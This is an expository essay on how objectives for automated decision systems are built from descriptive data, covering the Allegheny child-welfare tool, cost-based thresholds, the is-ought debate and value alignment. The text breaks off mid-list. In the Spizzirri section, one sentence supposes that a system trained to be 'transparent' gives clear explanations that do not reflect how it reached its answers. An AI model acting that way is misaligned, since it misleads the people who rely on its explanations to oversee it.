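# Setting the objectives of automated decision systems from data about what people do and say

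## What an objective contains and where its value judgements lie

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or strongly shapes the decisions that officials and companies make. Some systems act alone, such as the software that chooses the posts in a person's feed. Others produce a score that an employee reads before deciding. Official definitions cover both. The California Department of Technology's *Frequently Asked Questions* includes any score, classification or recommendation that serves to "assist or replace human discretionary decisionmaking" and materially affects people. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a similar scope and covers technology from fixed rules to advanced AI, so even a simple points table can count as an automated decision system.

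Every such system has an objective: the quantity that its builders set it to predict well or to maximise, with the weights, constraints and thresholds that turn this quantity into a decision. A lender's objective might be predicted repayment with a cut-off below which the bank refuses the loan. An objective is normative, meaning that it concerns what ought to be done or valued. The material that designers usually build it from is descriptive: records of what is the case, including what people chose, decided or said they valued. Philosophers discuss the gap between the two as the is-ought problem. Four kinds of descriptive data matter here:

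- Past institutional decisions, such as which applicants a bank accepted or which reports of neglect an agency investigated.
- Individual behaviour, such as clicks, purchases and the routes that drivers take.
- Labels, the marks that annotators attach to cases, for instance "abusive" on an online comment.
- Stated judgements: survey answers, votes, interviews, and choices in hypothetical dilemmas.

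### The parts of an objective

These systems use optimisation, which means finding the option that scores best on a stated goal. An optimisation problem has decision variables (what the decision-maker can change), an objective function (the goal as a formula) and constraints (what rules an option out). In fitting a straight line to data, for example, the variables are the slope and intercept, and the goal is to make the sum of squared errors as small as possible. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) argue that a modeller makes value judgements in each component, including those that look purely technical. For a system that decides about people, it helps to divide the objective more finely, into the outcome, the people counted, the weights, the time horizon, the constraints and the threshold.

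The Allegheny Family Screening Tool illustrates most of these parts. The child-welfare hotline of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used it since August 2016. When a caller alleges neglect, the tool uses county records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call screener decides whether to open an investigation. In *The Devil is in the Details*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool using data and model weights that the county supplied.

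The outcome is what the system predicts or promotes. The ACLU and *AI Mismatches* (2025), a study of risks in proposed AI systems, both describe the Allegheny model as estimating the probability that the agency will remove a child from home and place the child in foster care within two years. Allegheny County's public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, instead calls the score an estimate of the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". These outcomes differ because a child can suffer harm that nobody discovers, and an agency can remove a child who would have been safe at home. Foster placement is a proxy for harm, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters.

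A designer must also decide which people the objective counts, and how. The Allegheny model computes a probability for each child on a report, but the screener sees one result for the household. The ACLU describes a hypothetical family whose children, aged 5, 10 and 15, have scores of 5, 10 and 18, and whose youngest child is the alleged victim. The tool could show the screener all three scores, or only the 5. The county's rule takes the highest, which places the family under the "high-risk protocol" and requires an investigation unless a supervisor overrides it. The ACLU applied several such rules to referrals from 2010 to 2014, using the same underlying model. With individual scores, similar shares of Black and non-Black families received each score except 1 and 20. Under the household protocol, 33% of Black households and 20% of non-Black households were classed as high risk, and household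 size did not explain the gap. In favor of the county's rule, a screener who wants to protect every child in a home has reason to look at the one most at risk, and the county's policy of assessing all the children on a report is older than the tool. But this argument is about whom an investigation is for, which statistics about the model's accuracy do not settle.

An objective can omit people outside the decision. Laufer and colleagues give the example of residents downstream of a factory, who are harmed by its pollution and may not know about it. Who takes part in the design affects whose interests the objective includes. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) found that the external stakeholders named in Allegheny County's process evaluation were agency staff and leaders, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. The county also held six community meetings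 on the project, where presenters told residents that the tool used only data the county already owned. That statement did not address which outcome the tool should predict.

An objective that contains more than one good needs weights. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) uses six objectives for allocating donor hearts, including average life years gained per donor and average miles per donor, where fewer is better. The method rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 and asks stakeholders about the trade-offs. The rescaling affects what the weights mean. A weight on miles applies to the whole range from the worst value to the best, so for the same weight, a wider range makes each mile less important. Stakeholders may also disagree. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) criticises the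 common assumption that each application has a single controlling value waiting to be discovered.

The time horizon fixes how far ahead consequences count. Two years is the Allegheny figure; a harm in the third year does not exist for the model. In lending, a horizon can change which policy looks best. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) considers a lender that maximises

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{performance}+\lambda\times\text{fairness},$$

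where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on fairness to applicants. Before deployment, several values of λ can give policies on which nobody can improve in one respect without loss in the other. But loans change the people who receive them: repayment raises a credit score and default lowers it. On credit-score data, and under one way of counting costs, policies with a small λ later turned out worse than available alternatives. The smallest λ that avoided this grew as repayments raised scores more, relative to the damage from defaults.

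Laufer and colleagues give a real example from policing of a horizon that is too short. PredPol, a company since renamed Geolitica, sold software that used historical crime data to recommend where police should patrol, and critics accused it of amplifying old biases. Later researchers explained how that could happen by modelling a long run of recommendations instead of a single one. The software sends officers where police observed crime before. They observe more crime there because they are there, and their reports become data for the next recommendation. Each day's recommendation can fit the records well even as the recommendations drift away from where crime actually occurs. This explanation rests on models and simulations, so it is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect in any one city.

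Constraints rule options out before any comparison begins. Making a value a constraint has very different results from making it the goal, as Laufer and colleagues illustrate with a city's transport. The city can contract with private companies, which maximise profit subject to a required level of access for low-income neighbourhoods, or run a public agency that maximises access subject to a budget. A company has no reason to provide more access than the contract demands, so it usually does best by providing exactly the required minimum. The agency, by contrast, keeps extending access until it has spent its budget. Making a value the only objective can also be a mistake, because a carmaker that pursued only safety would build cars that don't move.

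A ban on certain records is also a constraint, and sometimes it barely reduces a model's measured performance. The Allegheny developers chose among models by AUC, which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child whom the agency later removed above a randomly chosen child whom it did not. When the ACLU retrained the model without juvenile-probation records, AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of households with a probation history that the tool labelled high risk fell by over 10%. Because AUC was nearly the same for both models, it gave little guidance on whether to use the records.

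The last part is the threshold, the score at which the system acts. In the version the ACLU describes, a score of 18 or higher triggers the high-risk protocol if at least one child on the report is under 16. The system recommends against investigating a household if every score is 12 or lower and every child is at least 7. The screener decides the cases in between.

Given all these choices, calling a decision "optimal" is weak praise. Laufer and colleagues point out that replacing "maximise" with "minimise" in a problem yields a solution that is just as optimal but has the opposite effect. They add that any decision is the solution to some optimisation problem, given a suitable goal and a narrow enough set of options. An official who defends a decision as optimal has therefore said little unless they also state the goal and which options were excluded.

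### Predicting a fact and prescribing a decision

Training a model to reproduce a large set of good decisions does not make these choices unnecessary. *Prescriptive Machine Learning for Automated Decision Making* (Hüllermeier, 2021) explains why learning to make decisions differs from ordinary prediction. Computer scientists train and grade predictive models against the ground truth, a fact that does not depend on the prediction. Tomorrow's weather, for example, will be the same whatever the forecast was. A patient likewise has a disease whether or not a doctor diagnoses it, but there is no true therapy plan to discover, so the doctor has to make one.

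Hüllermeier argues that the best therapy cannot serve as the truth because nobody can observe which therapy was best. That would require knowing how the same patient would have fared under every alternative. Records of past decisions show at most the result of the option someone took, and they reflect the preferences and errors of the people who decided. A model that copies these records perfectly therefore learns what those people did, which may not have been best.

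This argument involves two obstacles, a shortage of information about outcomes and the need to rank those outcomes. Better causal evidence reduces the first but not the second. Even a hospital that knew how each patient would do under each treatment would have to rank a treatment that adds a year of life with severe side effects against one that adds six months without them. Hüllermeier himself lists efficacy, side effects and cost as criteria that may conflict.

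Many deployed systems fall between the two cases. The Allegheny tool makes a prediction, and the county can check later whether a placement occurred. But the placement is an act of the agency, and the score influences which families the agency investigates. The ACLU notes that this makes "accuracy" hard to interpret, since the tool helps bring about the outcome its developers grade it against. Hüllermeier's condition for ordinary prediction is that the outcome exists independently of the forecast. The tool does not meet this condition, even though it only makes forecasts.

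His remedy is to build such systems on decision theory, which separates beliefs about what will happen from preferences among possible outcomes. The threshold is the simplest example of that separation.

### How costs fix a threshold

Take a system that must either act on a case or leave it alone: investigate a family, order a biopsy, block a payment. Let $p$ be the probability that action is warranted. Let $c_{FP}$ be the cost of acting wrongly (a false positive) and $c_{FN}$ the cost of failing to act when action was needed (a false negative), both relative to a correct decision. Acting is a mistake with probability $1-p$, so its expected cost is $(1-p)c_{FP}$. Leaving the case alone has an expected cost of $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is cheaper when

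$$(1-p)\,c_{FP} < p\,c_{FN}, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

Elkan (2001) gives a more general form of the rule in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* and stresses that costs can be things other than money, such as wasted time or the severity of an illness.

Suppose a needless investigation counts as a loss of 1 and a missed case as a loss of 4. The threshold is 1/(1+4), or 0.2. The system flags a family at 30% risk, because acting has an expected loss of 0.7 and waiting has one of 1.2. If the needless investigation instead counts as 4 and the missed case as 1, the threshold rises to 0.8. The system then does not flag the same family, because acting has an expected loss of 2.8 and waiting has one of 0.3. Only the ratio matters, so losses of 10 and 40 give the same threshold as 1 and 4.

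The facts about the family were the same in both calculations. More data can improve the 30% estimate. Data can also help measure the harms, for example by showing how often an investigation leads a parent to lose a job. But how bad losing a job is compared with leaving a child in danger is a value judgement, and the threshold cannot be computed without it.

Designers who don't state how bad each error is still judge it implicitly, because any threshold $t$ implies that a missed case is $(1-t)/t$ times as bad as a needless action. Elkan notes that standard learning methods aim at accuracy, the share of correct classifications, and so implicitly use a threshold of 0.5, which treats the two errors as equally bad. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, object that this is seldom defensible, since in criminal sentencing, for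 example, it treats wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad. They also used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them: ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and FAccT, which specialises in fairness and accountability.

The cost ratio implied by the Allegheny cut-off is hard to see for a different reason. Each of the 20 scores covers 5% of the children in the developers' test data, so a score of 18 places a child in roughly the top 15% but does not directly give a probability. The ACLU reports that even among children who scored 20, the agency removed fewer than half. By the formula, then, a rule that requires investigation at 18 treats a missed placement as worse than a needless investigation. Many people would agree that it is worse, but they cannot tell from the number 18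 how much worse the rule takes it to be.

The formula applies only when the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that among cases to which the model gives 30%, about 30% turn out to warrant action, and when each decision can be made independently of the others. A hospital with a fixed number of intensive-care beds cannot admit everyone above a threshold. It fills the beds from the top of the ranking, so the choice of how many beds to fund sets the cutoff, instead of the cost ratio.

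Costs may also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card payments, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by annoying the customer when it refuses a legitimate one. Approving a payment loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent and earns 2% if it is legitimate. On these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment at about 4%. A bank can work this out from its accounts. In medicine, costs vary because patients care about different things. Flores and colleagues mention prostate cancer screening, where a missed cancer can kill and needless treatment can cause erectile dysfunction. Using one cost ratio for everybody overrides differences in how patients weigh these harms.

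A designer can account for how bad each error is either during training, by penalising the worse error more heavily, or afterwards, by training without that penalty and applying a threshold to the predicted probabilities. Elkan recommended using a threshold for the standard methods he examined. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) likewise reports that this can give better decisions, even when they are judged by the same weighting of errors that the first method uses in training. A threshold also keeps the value judgement visible, because an outsider can ask what it is. If an agency changes its mind about how bad a needless investigation is, it can change the threshold without retraining the model.

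## Justifying the step from data to objective

Suppose a child-welfare agency wants to know how much worse a missed case is than a needless investigation. Its analysts study ten years of the agency's decisions and find that call screeners acted as if a missed case were four times as bad. The agency then gives its software the same ratio. The finding describes past decisions, and nothing in the files shows that it should determine how the software treats families from now on. The agency needs a further assumption, for instance that the software ought to weigh errors as the screeners did. Such an assumption is a bridge premise, a normative statement that justifies the step from descriptive data to an objective. Philosophers have long argued about whether anyone can take that step without one.

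### Hume's claim and Prior's counterexample

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume complained that writers on morality begin with proofs of God's existence or remarks about human affairs and then move, without explanation, from "is" to "ought". He found it "altogether inconceivable" that anyone could deduce one from the other. Philosophers shorten his claim to "no ought from is". Pigden (1989), in *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, gives the example that "God commands that I do X" does not entail "I ought to do X". The argument becomes valid if we add the premise "if God commands that I do X, then I ought to do X", but this premise is a moral principle.

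Pigden reads Hume as relying on the general rule of logic that the conclusion of a valid argument contains nothing new. The rule is true of syllogisms, the kind of argument Hume probably had in mind, because every term in the conclusion of a valid syllogism appears in its premises. But modern logic recognises valid arguments that break the rule, and in 1960 the logician Arthur Prior used some against Hume.

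Let P be the factual statement "tea-drinking is common in England" and let O be the moral statement "all New Zealanders ought to be shot". Prior's argument then runs as follows:

1. "P or O" follows from P, because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its parts is true.
2. If "P or O" is a moral statement, then step 1 has derived a moral conclusion from a purely factual premise.
3. If "P or O" is not a moral statement, then "P or O" and "not P" are both factual. Together they yield O, which is certainly moral.

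In either case, a moral conclusion follows from factual premises. Brown notes in *Two Versions of Hume's Law* that the dilemma depends on sorting every statement as either moral or non-moral. The logicians Gillian Russell and Greg Restall avoid it by defining "descriptive" and "normative" so that some statements are neither. In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell proves a precise version of Hume's claim as a case of a broader theorem about what some kinds of premises can never entail.

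Prior's argument is valid, but it is hard to see how anyone could learn a duty from it. Someone who accepts "P or O" only because P is true cannot then assert "not P". To accept both "P or O" and "not P", they would need another reason to believe "P or O", and that reason would supply the moral content.

### Two repairs

Pigden begins his repair by observing that the validity of Prior's argument doesn't depend on the word "ought" in its conclusion. The same fact about tea also implies that either tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. Pigden calls an expression vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if replacing it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type leaves the argument valid. He then proves that a predicate missing from the premises can only occur vacuously in the conclusion.

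The proof uses the fact that a logically valid argument stays valid whatever its non-logical words mean. Suppose that a valid argument has a predicate F in its conclusion but not in its premises, and that F is not vacuous, meaning that replacing it with some other predicate G would make the argument invalid. Then there is a possible situation in which the premises are true and the new conclusion is false. If F is reinterpreted to mean what G means, the premises are still true in that situation, because F does not occur in them, but the original conclusion is false. The original argument is therefore invalid, which contradicts the assumption that it is valid.

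This result preserves Hume's claim but makes it less dramatic. Nobody can derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, and that does not make hedgehogs mysterious, so Pigden denies that the result supports any theory of what morality is. The result also depends on treating "ought" as an ordinary word. Deontic logic, the branch that studies obligation and permission, treats it as a logical word with its own laws, which Pigden has to reject. Pigden's later paper *Hume on Is and Ought* cites a proof by Gerhard Schurz that allows for many deontic logics, provided that they contain no bridge principle linking facts to obligations. Under that condition, if factual premises yield a conclusion containing "we ought to smite the godless", they also yield a parallel one containing "we ought to smite the godly", so such an "ought" cannot guide a choice between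 actions.

Singer (2015), in *Mind the Is-Ought Gap*, wanted to keep deontic logic and explain why Prior's examples seem irrelevant. His version of Hume's claim is that no valid argument leads from non-normative premises to a "relevantly normative" conclusion, one that places substantive restrictions on what ought to happen in the situations the premises describe. "P or O" is not relevantly normative because it restricts what ought to happen only in situations where tea-drinking is uncommon, which the premise rules out.

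To make this exact, Singer represents a statement by the set of pairs $(w,n)$ that are compatible with it, where $w$ is a complete way the world might be and $n$ is a complete set of norms for acting. A statement is non-normative if, whenever its set contains a world paired with one set of norms, it contains that world paired with every set of norms. Let $A$ be the set for all the premises together and $C$ the set for the conclusion. If the argument is valid, every pair in $A$ is also in $C$, so

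$$A\subseteq C \quad\text{and therefore}\quad A\cap C=A.$$

Adding the conclusion to the premises rules out nothing more than the premises alone do. The premises rule out no norms in any world they leave open, so the premises and conclusion together rule out none there either.

Singer's example is Rachel, who is undecided about giving to charity. She considers at least two possibilities open, one in which the norms require her to give and one in which they permit her not to. She then hears a valid argument with factual premises and accepts the premises. They hold in both possibilities, so the conclusion does too, and she is as undecided as before. The agency's officials are in the same position if they don't yet know how much a missed case should count. A discovery about the screeners' past behaviour can help them decide only if they already accept some principle about what that behaviour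 is worth.

Singer's proof covers deductive arguments, but machine learning is mostly inductive, extending patterns from observed cases to new ones. He says that each inductive method would need its own examination. Ordinary statistical learning seems fairly clearly unable, on its own, to show what is right from data about what people do. A model trained on screeners' decisions estimates what screeners would decide about new families, which goes beyond the data but is still an estimate of what people would do. Someone could adopt an inductive rule that leads from "most screeners do this" to "this is right", but that rule would itself be a bridge premise.

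Neither repair has ended the dispute. Singer objects that "all citizens ought to vote" does not count as normative on Russell and Restall's definitions, so their theorem does not cover it. Maitzen still defends derivations of "ought" from "is" that he considers valid, non-trivial and based on true premises.

### Promises and natural facts

A different challenge to Hume's claim relies on the meanings of words. "Fritz is a bachelor, so he has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, because the same form of argument can lead from truth to falsehood. It is valid once we add what "bachelor" means. In 1964 the philosopher John Searle argued that promises allow a similar step from fact to duty. Suppose it is a fact that Smith promised to pay Jones $500. Anyone who understands promising knows that Smith thereby took on an obligation, so Smith ought to pay. Pigden points out that this does not refute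 the logical version of Hume's claim. Searle must instead be challenging the stronger claim that no principle true by definition connects facts to duties.

Thomson and Thomson replied that a promise does not always settle what someone ought to do, because Smith may need the $500 to save a relative from destitution. Searle's argument therefore needs the premise that nothing outweighs the promise, which looks like a moral judgement. Pigden thinks this reply is not enough, because Searle could still derive "if nothing outweighs the promise, Smith ought to pay", which is itself a substantive moral claim. He gives more weight to an objection he credits to R. M. Hare, that the conclusion is only that Smith ought to pay according to the rules of promising. Likewise, a chess player in check ought to get out of it, but only according to the rules of chess. Whether anyone has a moral duty to follow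 the rules is a further question.

Official rules have the same limit. If an agency's manual requires an investigation of every report about an infant, then according to the manual, screeners ought to investigate. A designer who builds this rule into software also assumes that the manual deserves to be followed. Some ordinary words conceal a similar step. Singer mentions "obnoxious", which might describe someone as loud and also implies that they ought not to be. A designer who shortens "annotators called this comment abusive" to "this comment is abusive" adds a judgement to a descriptive record.

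*Non-Naturalist Moral Realism, Autonomy* sets out another reply, from philosophical naturalists, who hold that natural facts, meaning ordinary facts about the world, make moral statements true. If they are right, some natural fact makes any given true moral statement true, so a statement of that fact cannot be true while the moral statement is false. In that sense, a natural statement entails a moral one. The paper calls this a plausibility argument at best, because it does not give a concrete example.

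Even if naturalism is true, a designer has to find out which natural facts are the moral ones. Suppose a patient's good just is a certain balance of pleasure over pain. A hospital could then measure goodness by measuring pleasure and pain, but it could not learn from those measurements that goodness consists in this balance. Pigden counts identities of this kind as moral claims, so they belong among the premises. This is why he finds naturalism compatible with the logical version of Hume's claim.

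### The argument applied to machines

Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, use Singer's version of the claim against a common proposal in value alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in keeping with human values. Researchers in this field often propose that a machine should learn those values by watching people. Kim and colleagues reply that "values" can mean either what people care about or sound ethical principles, and that observation alone can reveal only the first. Inferring "dishonesty is ethical" from "few people are honest" commits what they call the naturalistic fallacy, and they make the same charge against any method that infers ethical principles solely from behaviour.

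A designer could make the argument valid by adding a catch-all premise: "Machines ought to reflect observed human preferences and values." Kim and colleagues reject this premise as plainly unacceptable, because most people cheat a little and whole societies have practised and condoned slavery. A designer can keep bad behaviour out of the training data, but then the machine's norms come from the designer's judgement of what is bad. Kim and colleagues consider that reasonable if the designer states and defends the principles. They propose justifying principles independently and using data to check whether a particular action satisfies them.

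A robotic wheelchair learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. The result was good because the pedestrians were considerate. On a crowded New York street, the same method might have taught the wheelchair to jostle. The developers therefore made the ethical judgment when they chose whom it would watch.

*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018), an earlier version of the argument, adds that the catch-all premise defeats itself, because people do not want to have all the values that they observe in others. This supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that an instruction to reflect all observed values gives a machine conflicting orders. People's values include opinions about which human behaviour deserves copying, so the machine would have to copy both cheating and the disapproval of cheating. Ranking the two requires something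 other than the observed values.

A designer commits the fallacy by arguing that an objective is right because people behave in a certain way, and giving no other reason. The charge does not apply to every system that imitates people. Kim and colleagues illustrate the fallacy's consequences with Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from Twitter users in 2016 and was soon repeating their racist abuse. But a chatbot that copies phrases makes no inference about ethics, and its builders could have wanted it to sound like its users without thinking that its users were good. Tay is better evidence that the catch-all premise is false. The objections to that premise do not refute narrower ones. For example, someone can accept that a navigation app ought to offer drivers the kind of route they usually choose without accepting that systems ought to copy practices such as slavery.

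In *The Specification Trap* (2026; first appeared in 2025), Spizzirri considers a more careful designer, who openly assumes that people have a utility function (a rule that assigns a number to each outcome) and uses data only to estimate it. He argues that this "relocates the is-ought gap rather than crossing it". In his view, the assumption that human values take this form is false, and it is a normative commitment presented as a modelling choice.

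The designer assumes that people's choices fit some utility function and that the system ought to maximise that function. The first claim is descriptive, and data can count against it, for example if someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The second is normative, and Spizzirri is right that no estimate supports it. But any valid argument for an objective has a normative premise, including the arguments he would accept. About the most a designer can do is state that premise so that critics can examine it. The objection therefore succeeds against someone who claims to have obtained values from data alone, but it does not settle whether the premise is a good one.

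Spizzirri argues against the step from data to objective by relying on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy share no common measure. A utility function ranks every pair of outcomes, so if Berlin is right, no such function can represent human values completely. Philosophers dispute Berlin's view, and Spizzirri mostly cites its influence instead of defending it. Even if it is true, an objective for scheduling hospital appointments does not have to represent all human values. Spizzirri also considers systems that keep several objectives separate. He replies that they must still choose one action, which requires an implicit weighting, an arbitrary choice or a human decision. Human officials face the same difficulty, though, and people may accept an official's choice as legitimate without believing that it reflects the one correct weighting.

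The gap between "is" and "ought" is one of three problems in Spizzirri's "specification trap". The others are Berlin's pluralism and the way a deployed system changes the world its objective was written for. For example, a system trained to be "transparent" may learn to give clear explanations that do not reflect how it reached its answers, a distinction the original objective did not make. Spizzirri argues that the usual remedy for each problem fails because of another of the three, and that the trap closes once an objective stops changing in response to what it governs. He accepts that a fixed objective is often adequate for a limited tool that people monitor from outside. Many systems that only advise an official fit this description. Continual updating helps with a changing world, but it does not close the gap between "is" and "ought". New data can show that an objective's effects have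 changed, but calling a revision an improvement still requires a standard.

### Three gaps between data and objective

Spizzirri notes that a person who picks option A over option B may be acting on a deep commitment or a whim, conforming to others, or misunderstanding the options. He concludes that no further behavioural data could resolve this ambiguity, because it lies between what people chose and what they ought to choose. Much of it, however, is ordinary uncertainty about the person, which a researcher can reduce by repeating the question in clearer words or asking for reasons. Once we understand the choice, we would still have to decide how much weight it deserves, which is a separate problem and needs a different remedy. A third problem concerns what the data measure.

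Suppose a hospital wants software to choose patients for the few places in its extra-care programme, and it has records of whom its doctors chose in the past.

The statistical gap exists when the same data fit several objectives. If doctors mostly chose patients who were both old and very ill, the records fit a policy of favouring the old and a policy of favouring the sick equally well. Records about young patients who were very ill could distinguish the two. More data of the right kind often help, but researchers have proved that for some kinds of behaviour, several objectives would fit even unlimited data.

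The measurement gap exists when the data record a proxy. *(Machine) Learning to Be Like Thee?* (Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito, 2023) describes US software that predicted health-care needs from patients' past spending and favoured white people over people of colour. Past spending probably reflects wealth more than need. More spending records would give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, but new measurements, such as test results, could narrow the gap.

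Even if the hospital knew for certain that its doctors gave priority to the sickest patients, and could measure sickness perfectly, it would not follow that the programme ought to take the sickest first. Perhaps it ought to take the patients whom extra care would help most, who may not be the sickest. More records of what doctors did cannot settle which group should come first.

Mistaking one gap for another leads to the wrong remedy. Pérez Blázquez and Hipólito distinguish data that under-represent some groups, which they think developers can eventually fix, from data that accurately represent an unjust society. They also describe a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned because it discriminated against women. The training data contained mostly men because the company employed mostly men. The data may have been an accurate record of the company, in which case a larger sample of the same records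 would have led to the same discrimination. The error was to treat that record as a standard for future hiring.

Data can still matter to a normative argument. In another of Prior's examples, undertakers are church officers, so if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent too. The fact about undertakers creates no duty, but it shows that a duty we already accept applies to them. Facts can also undermine a bridge premise, for instance by showing that the experts it relies on keep contradicting themselves.

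### Bridge premises that a designer can state

Designers can choose from several bridge premises. Each justifies only some uses of data, and the agency with the 4-to-1 ratio would need at least one.

**Satisfying preferences matters.** A navigation app can rely on this premise when past trips indicate that a driver will accept five extra minutes to avoid a motorway. Kim and colleagues object that a utility function estimated from choices measures only what people prefer, whereas classical utilitarians used "utility" to mean something good in itself, such as happiness. People sometimes prefer what harms them or others, and people who have long been deprived may have learned to want little. A defender can narrow the premise by treating preferences as one reason among others, which counts most when the person understood the options and bears the consequences. The narrower premise supports avoiding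 the motorway, but not taking a shortcut that sends heavy traffic past a school. It gives the agency almost no support for relying on its screeners' preferences about errors, because those errors affect other people's children.

**The institution has lawful authority.** If a legislature or public body has the power to settle a question, a designer can take the objective from its statute or published policy. Past decisions by its staff are a weaker basis, since staff may have departed from the policy. A screener who may decide one case also usually has no authority to set a cost ratio for all of them. But lawful bodies have ordered grave injustices and, as with promises, the law alone establishes only what ought to happen according to the law. Defenders can reply that people who disagree still need a common decision, and that a body answerable to voters and courts gives even its opponents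 some reason to comply, as long as it respects basic rights. This reply supports the body's authority to set the ratio but does not show that the ratio is correct. It also assumes that officials knew what they were deciding, which is doubtful if they approved a cut-off score without seeing the cost ratio it implied.

**Experts are reliable.** On this premise, the screeners' decisions are evidence of the right answer, much as a doctor's diagnosis is evidence of a disease. Kim and colleagues examine a system by Anderson and Anderson that learned general principles from professional ethicists' judgements about particular cases. They object that nobody can check whether the ethicists are reliable without independently knowing the right answers, and that anyone who knew those answers could use them directly. They add that experts disagree, that irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral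 intuitions, and that ethicists' intuitions differ little from other people's. But checking reliability doesn't require a complete list of right answers. Experts can prove unreliable by misjudging uncontroversial cases, or by judging two cases differently when they differ only in an irrelevant detail. Passing such tests is modest evidence that experts are reliable on hard cases, where they disagree most. The premise is safer for the factual parts of an objective, such as how long a patient will live, because later events show who was right.

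**People would endorse the result on reflection.** This premise allows a designer to discount hasty or misinformed answers and to correct the data instead of copying them. But nobody observes what people would think after ideal reflection, so designers may substitute their own opinions. Reflection may also leave people as divided as before, and a cruel person with full information can remain cruel. Part of the premise can still be tested. The agency could show screeners and parents how many families a 4-to-1 ratio would flag and how many cases it would miss, let them revise the ratio, and ask again a month later. An answer people still give after this is a better basis for the software than one inferred from old files. If people still disagree, the agency needs another way to decide between their answers.

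One justification is that a fair procedure produced the result. Kim and colleagues reconstruct an argument of this kind from a project that combined people's answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. The project used a version of the Borda count, in which each voter ranks the options and each option earns points according to its position. The argument's first premise is that people collectively gave one option the most points, and its second is that the option with the most points is the right thing to do. The conclusion that this option is right follows from the premises, but the second premise is doubtful. Kim and colleagues note that in 1838 Pennsylvania legislators voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote, which was wrong despite having majority support.

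A designer can instead rely on a weaker premise, that when people reasonably disagree, a system may follow the result of a fair procedure, within limits that protect basic rights. The premise is only that the result is an acceptable basis for action, so a losing voter can accept it and still think it mistaken. The Pennsylvania vote does not refute this weaker premise, because it took away a basic right. But the votes cannot determine which rights the procedure may not override, who takes part, which options they rank or how the points add up, so someone has to decide these separately.

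## Choosing the outcome to predict or maximise

A hospital may decide to give extra care to its sickest patients, but its records don't directly measure how sick each patient is. They contain diagnoses, test results, hospital stays and bills. The hospital has to choose one of these, or some combination, as the target variable, which is the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Researchers call this step problem formulation.

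### How an aim becomes a variable

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe how one company chose an outcome to predict. One of the two worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce firm and interviewed its staff. A subsidiary, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers "leads", the contact and financial details of people who wanted a car loan but had poor credit or a short credit history. The project manager wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them.

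Staff at CarCorp disagreed about what made a sales lead good. Some looked at the person's salary, others at whether the dealer had the right car in stock. They agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and chose to judge leads by whether the dealer could finance the purchase. Dealers approve loans by different standards, so the task became matching each person with the dealer most likely to approve their loan. But few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved, so the data scientists had too few examples to learn from.

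The team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about 10% of leads and only as ranges. Analysts then pointed out that, according to market research, applicants with scores above 500 were much more likely to get a loan, so the team redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500. Many people fell in the 476–525 range, which straddles the cut-off, and the best models could sort them only slightly better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

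Each substitution was sensible, but the two versions would have treated people differently. Matching would have given almost everyone a chance with some dealer, but it would also have copied the dealers' past preferences, including any prejudice. The cut-off might have led dealers to consider people they used to overlook, but it would have excluded everyone below 500, even those whom some dealer would have financed. Passi and Barocas do not think either version is obviously fairer. They report that the staff never discussed which was fairer, and that the choice depended much more on what data was available and what more data would cost. This account comes from one project, which they chose because problem formulation was easy to see in it, but they noticed similar patterns in the company's other projects.

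### Testing whether a proxy fits

CarCorp's data scientists could measure how well they predicted credit scores, but this did not show how well a credit score indicated a good lead. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, recommend methods from the social sciences for this second problem. They use the term "construct" for something that cannot be observed directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness or a defendant's risk of reoffending. Researchers have to infer a construct from things they can observe, and they should state and test the assumptions they make in doing so.

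A measure should be reliable, giving similar results at different times if what it measures has not changed. One New York teacher with over 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next on a model of teacher effectiveness. His teaching is very unlikely to have changed that much. Britain's Universal Credit benefit system measured income over a one-month window. If a worker's monthly wages arrived on 30 March and 29 April, the system could count both as one month's pay and cut the benefit.

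A measure can also be reliably wrong. Jacobs and Wallach therefore list seven aspects of validity:

- **Face validity:** the results look plausible. This is only a first check.
- **Content validity:** the measure covers what belongs to the construct and nothing else. COMPAS, a tool that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. This leaves out crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests.
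- **Convergent validity:** the measure agrees with other measures that researchers have already validated. Two scores that both rely on arrests will agree with each other, but this is no evidence that either is right.
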